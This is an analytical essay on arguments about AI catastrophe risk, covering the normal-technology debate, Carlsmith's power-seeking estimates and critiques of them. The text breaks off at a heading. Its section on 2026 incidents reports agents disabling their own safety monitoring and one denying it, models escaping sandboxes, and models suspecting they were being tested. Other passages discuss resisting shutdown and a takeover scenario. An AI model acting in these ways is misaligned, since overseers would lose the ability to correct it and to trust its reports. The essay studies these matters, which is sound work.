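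There are also signs that progress has accelerated. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict company code they had not seen. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual formulas would have suggested a slowdown. The earlier smooth trend has therefore changed at one company, but the figures don't show how much of the change came from AI doing research. Better prediction also need not mean an equal improvement in the models' work.

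The best evidence for the sceptics is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark put these tasks at 33 times the length found in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length found in Google's. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, was off by a factor of more than 110 for both companies.

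A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, the real figure would be about 20 months behind the forecast. The forecast would then be early but otherwise sound. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's task lengths grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the delay may be getting longer.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the case for imminent superintelligence combines claims about direction with claims about speed and scale. The results of 2026 support the claims about direction. They refute the claims that language models cannot reason and that progress is not accelerating, and they weaken the claim that only people can guide AI research. They do not refute LeCun's prediction that language models alone will never become superintelligent, or Newport's that new inventions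 are necessary. But these predictions are less reassuring now, since AI may help find what is missing. Even if they are correct, people could still misuse AI to cause a catastrophe, since that does not require superintelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan, the critic of fairness research, is also the best-known advocate of the second argument. He and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep control of, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

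Their argument depends on distinguishing stages that people often treat as one. A review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's spread among law firms is diffusion. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption and a slower process of adaptation, and listed what slows each stage.

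| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A legal research tool | A capable model may be too unreliable for a product |
| Early adoption | Individual lawyers try the tool | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms change how they divide and charge for work | Organisations, laws and customs are slow to change |

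Electricity shows why the last stage can take longest. Steam-powered factories ran on one central engine, and replacing it with an electric motor brought little advantage, as Narayanan told O'Reilly. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories, about 40 years after electricity became available.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for safety also slows AI's progress in dangerous uses. The program AlphaZero could master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough before it could learn on real roads. They also examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including scoring defendants, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

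An AI that does the main task of a job well may still not replace the worker. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

### Control without superhuman intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the thing to measure is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They say people have gained power through tools while their brains stayed much the same. They are replying to the common assumption that only something equally intelligent could control a superintelligence. Narayanan returned to the theme in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

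The pair accept that computers can far surpass people at chess, where raw calculation decides the result, but think few real-world tasks are like that. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They also distinguish alignment from control, which prevents damage whatever a system's goals are, for example by limiting what it can access and checking what it does. They expect human work to increasingly consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

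The escapes from testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 count against that claim. The pair would expect control to improve as companies correct such failures, but these two companies had more expertise than almost any customer will have. The next section examines the separate question of whether a capable system would turn against people.

### Resilience as the preferred policy

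Slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) and elsewhere in the exchange, accepted their view of the economy but thought the dangers of AI abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market.

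Their answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, group the measures into four kinds:

- Protecting democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and institutions, for example through research on risks and technical expertise in government.
- Preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.
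- Spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

The first three should help however AI develops. The pair admit that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Kapoor and Narayanan think it cannot work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best. Relying on a few approved models also means that one flaw exposes everyone who uses them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather block later steps in an attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which also stops attackers who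 don't use AI.

Their own theory implies that this plan would be hard to carry out. A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI has to buy a product, train staff and change its routines, while an attacker can skip most of that. They admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are at risk, and that the US government has done little to build resilience. Limiting access for a few months could therefore be valuable if defenders used the time, and the pair accept that it might help in the short run.

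### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes six of the essay's claims. AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, wrote it with the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

Alexander and his colleagues think the essay's account of diffusion looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that diffusion depends on how much people use a product and for what, rather than on access alone. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it only for tasks such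 as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The second part of this objection is stronger. In the group's scenario, the users who matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company that builds AI can use its newest model at once, without waiting for customers or regulators. AI research could therefore speed up even while hospitals and law firms change slowly.

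The group answers the example of self-driving cars, which took decades to develop, by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Development was slow because current AI needs far more examples than a person does, and nobody has shown that AI always will. The essay also argues that some knowledge requires experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials, and that society will not let these go much faster. The group thinks AI that needed fewer examples could learn a lot from existing records and from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT each day.

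On superintelligence, the group compares the claim that intelligence is too vague to measure with a joke paper proving that no machine can be larger than a human, because "larger" might refer to height, weight or volume. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger. Alexander adds that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so humans are unlikely to be as good at it as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor think he missed their point. They were comparing AI with trained teams who have data and software, not with unaided brains, and they believe such teams already learn most of what the evidence can reveal about an election. A forecasting contest could settle this disagreement.

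The group's other three objections concern safety. It argues that control is not enough without alignment, that society cannot set some dangers aside as "speculative", and that society should prepare before a danger is close. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They generally hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs, and should prefer measures that help no matter which side turns out to be right.

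### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Alexander thinks the central disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay barely discussed it. They replied in September 2025 that better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system, and that researchers were nowhere near achieving recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, though, they accepted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

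By July 2026 that qualification had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan gave more detail in a note on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does. He warns that handing tasks to AI may not automate the whole process, and that automating the process may not speed up progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release new features only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and thinks this human bottleneck also keeps them in control. A process that ran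 entirely without people could destroy that control, so he suggests regulating such processes directly.

A bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up research, but the speedup can still be large. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work in AI research at their present speed, while machines do the rest instantly. Research would then go up to ten times as fast, because the human tenth would take as long as before. At that limit, a decade of progress would take a year. If the human share fell to a twentieth, the limit would double to twenty times.

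Computing power might impose a lower limit, because experiments take time to run however quickly AI designs them. A model that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, so TasteVal is relevant here too. Naam, whose sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) appeared in September, can still fairly reply that nobody has seen a full loop. The acceleration at OpenAI is consistent with an early loop, but more hardware or better human ideas could also have caused it.

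### How fast AI is spreading

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the small share of hours, while the AI Futures Project replies that briefly consulting AI can shape an important decision, such as the level of a tariff.

The employment studies of 2026 fit gradual change better than sudden upheaval. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a clear fall in total staff. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring,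 and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

If AI caused the 19% gap, it did so within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is fast compared with electricity. But the gap affects one age group in some occupations. These studies support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but they provide almost no evidence about catastrophe, because a company could use AI to automate its research, or a terrorist could use it to get help with a pathogen, without changing national employment figures.

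### Observations that would favour each side

Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. An agent that matches professionals on two in five freelance projects is closer to such an assistant than anything available when he said this, but few people would leave it to work unchecked.

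| What to watch | Would favour slow, controllable change | Would favour rapid, dangerous change |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Companies automate nearly all tasks, but progress barely quickens | Progress keeps accelerating as people do less of the work |
| Length of real tasks | Results inside companies stay far behind the forecasts | The gap closes |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained teams with simple tools keep up with AI | AI clearly beats them |
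| High-stakes decisions | Hospitals and armies test new models for years | They hand over decisions within months of a model's release |
| Computer security | Defenders use AI to fix flaws before attackers exploit them | Attacks outpace repairs at hospitals and utilities |
| Control | Simple safeguards contain more capable models | Escapes become more frequent or harder to detect |

AI companies hold much of this evidence. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders could not tell how much the agents had copied. They still counted the experiment as more evidence that agents can work for long periods with little help. Kapoor and Narayanan also want developers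 to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten successive steps will finish the whole job only about 35% of the time.

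## Testing the argument that AI could cause human extinction

Very capable AI could arrive soon and still harm nobody. To wipe out humanity by the loss-of-control route, an AI system would need a reason to act against people and the means to defeat them. The usual argument that it would have both rests on four premises:

1. Goals are hard to specify.
2. Power and self-preservation help with almost any goal.
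3. A capable system would therefore resist correction.
4. It would be capable enough to win.

Two people can accept all four premises and still disagree greatly about the danger, because "hard" and "capable enough" are vague and none of the premises includes a timeframe.

### Carlsmith's six estimates

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises and estimated the chance that each would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans and carry them out, understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

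| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
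| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His 40% for the difficulty of alignment reflects that developers pick systems that behave well by some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals those systems end up with. But he also thought that training a system hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests should reveal many problems unless the system hides them. His other 40% reflects the gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the permanent defeat of everyone. He expected the world to have some chance of correcting the problem before it went that far.

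None of the six premises is about extinction. People could lose all power over their future and stay alive, so by Carlsmith's figures the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone by 2070 is below 5%.

Changing one or two estimates can change the product substantially. Raising the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 80% gives 10.3%, and also doubling the chance that the damage grows into permanent defeat gives 20.6%. Putting the difficulty of alignment at 10% instead lowers the total to 1.3%. A reader who has concluded from recent progress that companies can and will build such systems might set the top two rows at 100%, which gives 9.9% without changing any estimate of how such systems would behave.

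When Carlsmith varied the figures himself, his total ranged from about 1% with optimistic figures to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also mentions that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. So critics who call the 5% unreliable are making a point that Carlsmith already made. The estimates for each premise are more useful than the total, because two people can compare theirs to find out which premise they disagree about.

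### Whether the number of steps lowers the answer

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thinks Carlsmith's method pushed the estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and give each step something near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who multiplied the probabilities that Donald Trump would survive each stage of the race for the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

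The steps towards an AI disaster may share a cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is badly prepared for AI, in which case each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If the world is well prepared, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. But the real chance of all five is about 30%, nearly all of it from the case where the world is badly prepared. If the first step happens, the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%.

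Carlsmith's estimates are meant to allow for this, since each assumes that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to imagine how much learning that those premises were true would change their minds. He also regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to keep his figures consistent.

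Soares's own quick estimates for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He adds that survival can be split into steps too. If humanity needs twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community, and the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. In his view, some claims do require many things to go right or wrong, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack. An argument should be split only into steps that its conclusion requires.

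Soares gives a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, but splitting the argument into different steps can't show that his 69% estimate is right. He bases that estimate on his beliefs that alignment is very hard and that a system able to do great damage could soon do far worse.

Carlsmith has since moved closer to Soares's view. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. This figure has no deadline and covers more than power-seeking, so it isn't directly comparable with his original 5%. He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building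 superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem in time, and working through that plan in detail made him more pessimistic.

### Wanting power and wanting it at any price

More money would help the philosopher David Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the example to separate three claims that writers on AI often run together:

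- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore seek power.
- Many would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek power no matter how much it harms everyone else. Thorstad does not dispute that power is useful, but he thinks the argument's defenders have not shown that such agents are likely.

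One defence of the argument is that developers keep building systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. The familiar examples of misalignment are much less serious and involve very simple systems. An agent trained to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

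That reply is weak evidence of how a model would act. It shows that a model can recognise an atrocity when somebody describes one, but a system working alone for days would have to notice for itself that a step was wrong and then decide not to take it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of problems, most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes favour the choice that leaves more options open. Suppose an agent has to pick one of four states to stay in for good, and one of them is "off". If someone shuffles the values of the four states in every possible way, "off" comes out best in only a quarter of the cases. With a hundred states, it comes out best in 1%. Turner and colleagues inferred that capable agents would tend to resist shutdown, and conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

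Thorstad replies that an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have reason to stay switched on, so an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown is weak evidence that it would harm anyone. He adds that "power" in the theorem means only an agent's ability to reach its own goals, whatever they are.

In his next reply, he supposes that engineers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", which has no exit and thousands of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Counting states in the same way implies that most agents would choose to go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states doesn't predict what agents do, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

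He also objects that nobody picks an agent's values at random. A decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing is unlikely to rob, blackmail or murder her, even though there are far more ways to harm her than to help her across. The likelihood of harm depends on how the agent came to have its values, which for an AI system means its training.

This last reply is the most convincing, but it raises again Carlsmith's worry that developers don't directly control what training produces. Thorstad also considers what a wide range of agents would do, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. With many developers, some of them careless, a rare fault could cause an incident. The faulty system would be less likely to defeat humanity, because it would also face all the AI systems still working for people. Thorstad has shown that catastrophe doesn't follow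 from intelligence and a goal alone, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is improbable.

### Understanding human values and acting on them

Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligence would ignore human values. Many people share the intuition that a machine foolish enough to turn the world into paperclips would not be intelligent enough to take it over.

Bostrom answers that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing but would never change its goal to winning. People can also understand wishes they don't share, as a good swindler does with his victim's.

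But Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so Mitchell could accept it and still think that indifference to people is unlikely in practice. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have said about right and wrong, and developers then train them to behave well. This makes a model much less likely to misread an instruction the way King Midas's wish was misread. It doesn't guarantee that the model will follow a rule when breaking it would help finish a job. The best evidence on that comes from observing how models behave, and Mitchell made her remark in 2024, before companies had agents that could work for long on their own.

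### How everyone could die

Gary Marcus's main objection is that even if a superintelligence had a motive to attack people and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he thinks the people who give these warnings know nothing about how wars work and underrate humanity.

The best argument Marcus knows that AI could cause human extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals, that the resulting goals will differ from the intended ones, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would have no reason to keep people alive. Marcus values the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how humanity would die unconvincing.

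Soares sketched one such scenario in his comments on Carlsmith. In it, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. The system would need only an internet connection to start, since it could earn money anonymously and hire people to do the laboratory work. Living cells already build complicated molecular machinery, so Soares believes the main obstacle is working out the design, which a superintelligence could do by thinking.

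Carlsmith doubts that the ability to build microscopic machines would appear all at once. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and he similarly expects AI systems to do some impressive things before they can build such machines, which would give people some warning. He also finds catastrophe scenarios much harder to construct without microscopic machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. He notes that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and experiments, all of which take time.

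Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that Marcus is asking for too much. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Any one detailed scenario is also improbable, so showing that it has flaws doesn't refute the general claim. But the chess comparison assumes that skill alone decides the outcome. In a real conflict, the less skilled side may own the power stations and have AI systems of its own. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing most people, because the attack would have to reach people on remote islands and in submarines.

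Marcus's objection is therefore a good reason to lower the probability of extinction. It is a weaker reason to lower the probability of permanent loss of control, and no reason to lower the probability of a disaster that kills millions. It would reduce Carlsmith's 5% only slightly, since that figure is the probability that humans lose power to AI, whether or not they go extinct.

The warnings that Carlsmith expects would be less likely if AI made a sudden leap in intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that predictions of such a leap rest on implausible assumptions about growth. The outcome depends on whether each round of self-improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points. If each later round adds 20% less than the one before, the total gain can never exceed 50 points, but if each adds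 10% more, the total passes 11,000 after fifty rounds. Thorstad thinks the leading philosophical arguments for a leap, by Bostrom and David Chalmers, do not overcome the reasons for scepticism.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, and he says he gives self-improvement less weight than other writers do. But slower growth in capabilities would still make his conclusion less likely, because people would have more time to notice and correct failures before the damage became permanent.

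### Blaming human frailty

Some critics accept that AI could be dangerous but place the danger in people, who are reckless, greedy, short-sighted and inclined to believe hype. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. Reducing the relevant kinds of frailty would therefore reduce the risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
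4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The claim that frailty must always play a part is hard to defend without making it trivial. Several research groups might each act responsibly and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can answer that failing to foresee the combination was itself a frailty. But by that standard every harm from any technology is due to frailty, and the claim is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

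The conclusion also does not follow easily. To know which frailties matter, somebody has to study how a takeover might happen, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues add that people usually learn to handle a technology through its failures, while a hostile superintelligence might allow only one attempt. People may also be unable to overcome their weaknesses in time. Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

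Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument makes an important point, because curbing familiar human failings would reduce many serious AI risks, but that it does not justify neglecting takeover scenarios. This conclusion seems right. Better security and less haste would help regardless of one's view of superintelligence, and Carlsmith's estimates already depend partly on how careless developers and their customers are.

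### Counting on a chance to intervene

Another popular reply is that people will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and electricity, much as people need plants to produce oxygen, and so would have reason to keep them alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

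Swoboda and colleagues call these opportunities checkpoints. Their version of the argument has three premises: a dangerous superintelligence could arise only by passing several checkpoints, these include the ones listed below, and people can step in at each one.

- People decide whether to build a superintelligence at all.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
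- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes threatening.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would offer little protection. By definition, a superintelligence is much better than people at planning, persuading and hacking. It could earn its own money, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. It might also become so integrated into power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

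This answer assumes a system with all the abilities in the definition. Such a system would get past the later checkpoints, but systems with only some of those abilities may come first. One of these might be good at hacking but bad at hiding, or might depend on a data centre that its owner can disconnect. Each time people caught one, they could improve their defences against the next. The later checkpoints therefore offer more protection if abilities grow gradually and unevenly than if a superintelligence appears suddenly.

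Swoboda and colleagues see the decision whether to build a superintelligence as a more promising checkpoint, but using it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New models have had abilities that their makers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but false explanations. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading company stopped. A company that stops alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is right to treat the future as a matter of human choice, but that it faces serious obstacles.

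### Misbehaving agents in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for the Medicare health system. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

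Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are closer to the premise about resisting correction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

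If over-persistence is the explanation, the agents would have treated a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing the job, and need not have wanted power or freedom. That is reassuring about their motives, but it is also a small example of what proponents of the catastrophe argument predict, because an ordinary goal gave an agent a reason to remove a means of control.

Testing has stopped the release of at least one model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company stopped the earlier model before the public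 could use it, but the case also shows that a leading developer can still train a new model and find that it behaves worse than intended.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is an enclosed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. But compared with other recent Claude models, the model's responses more often included a suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

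The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the same problem in a different evaluation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave just as well when it isn't, but the test can't establish that. Good results are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they would be if the model had no such suspicion, though the suspicion is not evidence that the model hides bad intentions.

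### Faulty products or early warnings

Jerry Kaplan, who has worked in AI for nearly five decades, told Lehmann in October 2026 that the public debate was a "clown show". He dismisses as nonsense the idea that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He sees agents differently because they can act, but he wants people to address nearer, more ordinary problems, such as cybersecurity and product liability. On this view, an agent that breaks into a computer system is a dangerous product, and its maker should be liable for the damage.

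AI safety researchers are more inclined to see these failures as a warning about later systems. Carlsmith expected such failures before any catastrophe and called them warning shots. He and Hubinger are worried because nobody has a reliable way to align a much more capable system, so a fault that does little damage now may do far more when the agent is better at planning and hiding.

Kaplan's reading and theirs are largely compatible. Making companies pay for the damage would give them a reason to fix the faults that safety researchers fear. Kaplan also attacks a weaker argument than Carlsmith's, which doesn't require a machine to be conscious or resentful. The main disagreement is over whether the same faults would become much more dangerous in more capable systems, and incidents involving today's agents can't settle that.

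### From a misbehaving agent to extinction

An agent that breaks a rule has met only a small part of what the extinction argument requires. To end humanity, a system or group of systems would also have to do all of the following:

- It would pursue a goal beyond the task that people had set, for long enough to carry out a large plan.
- It would keep going when success meant killing people, which is a far greater step than using a password without permission.
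- It would escape notice or survive being noticed, and secure computers, electricity and repairs without relying on people who wanted to stop it.
- It would defeat governments, companies and the AI systems working for them.
- It would kill everyone, including people in places that are hard to reach, or leave too few survivors for humanity to recover.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The incidents therefore do little to support a forecast of extinction within a few years. They are more relevant to Carlsmith's premise that developers will find it hard to build systems that stay within bounds, and a reader might reasonably raise the premise's 40% probability. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's test is a reason to lower it, though a weaker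 one than if the model had been less suspicious. Nobody can convert either test percentage into a chance of extinction, because a sandbox test measures how often a model breaks a limit, not how far it would go.

Much then depends on how people respond to the failures they see. Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and treaties, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect bans on research and intense international cooperation. Soares expects very little response, arguing that the coronavirus pandemic was a $10 trillion warning and governments still did not stop risky experiments on viruses. He also thinks few systems would be able to kill 50 million people without being able to kill everyone, so the warning might never come.

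The events of 2026 were a much smaller test, and the results were mixed. Companies paused some tests and held back a model, but the US and Chinese governments dismissed the warnings.

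## Reading expert surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can use test results and incidents to calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so people often ask experts to estimate it. Both sides of the dispute can cite a survey. In one, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would end in human extinction or something about as bad. These results don't contradict each other, because researchers were asked what worried them most in the first survey and how likely such an outcome was in the second.

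### A greatest worry and a probability

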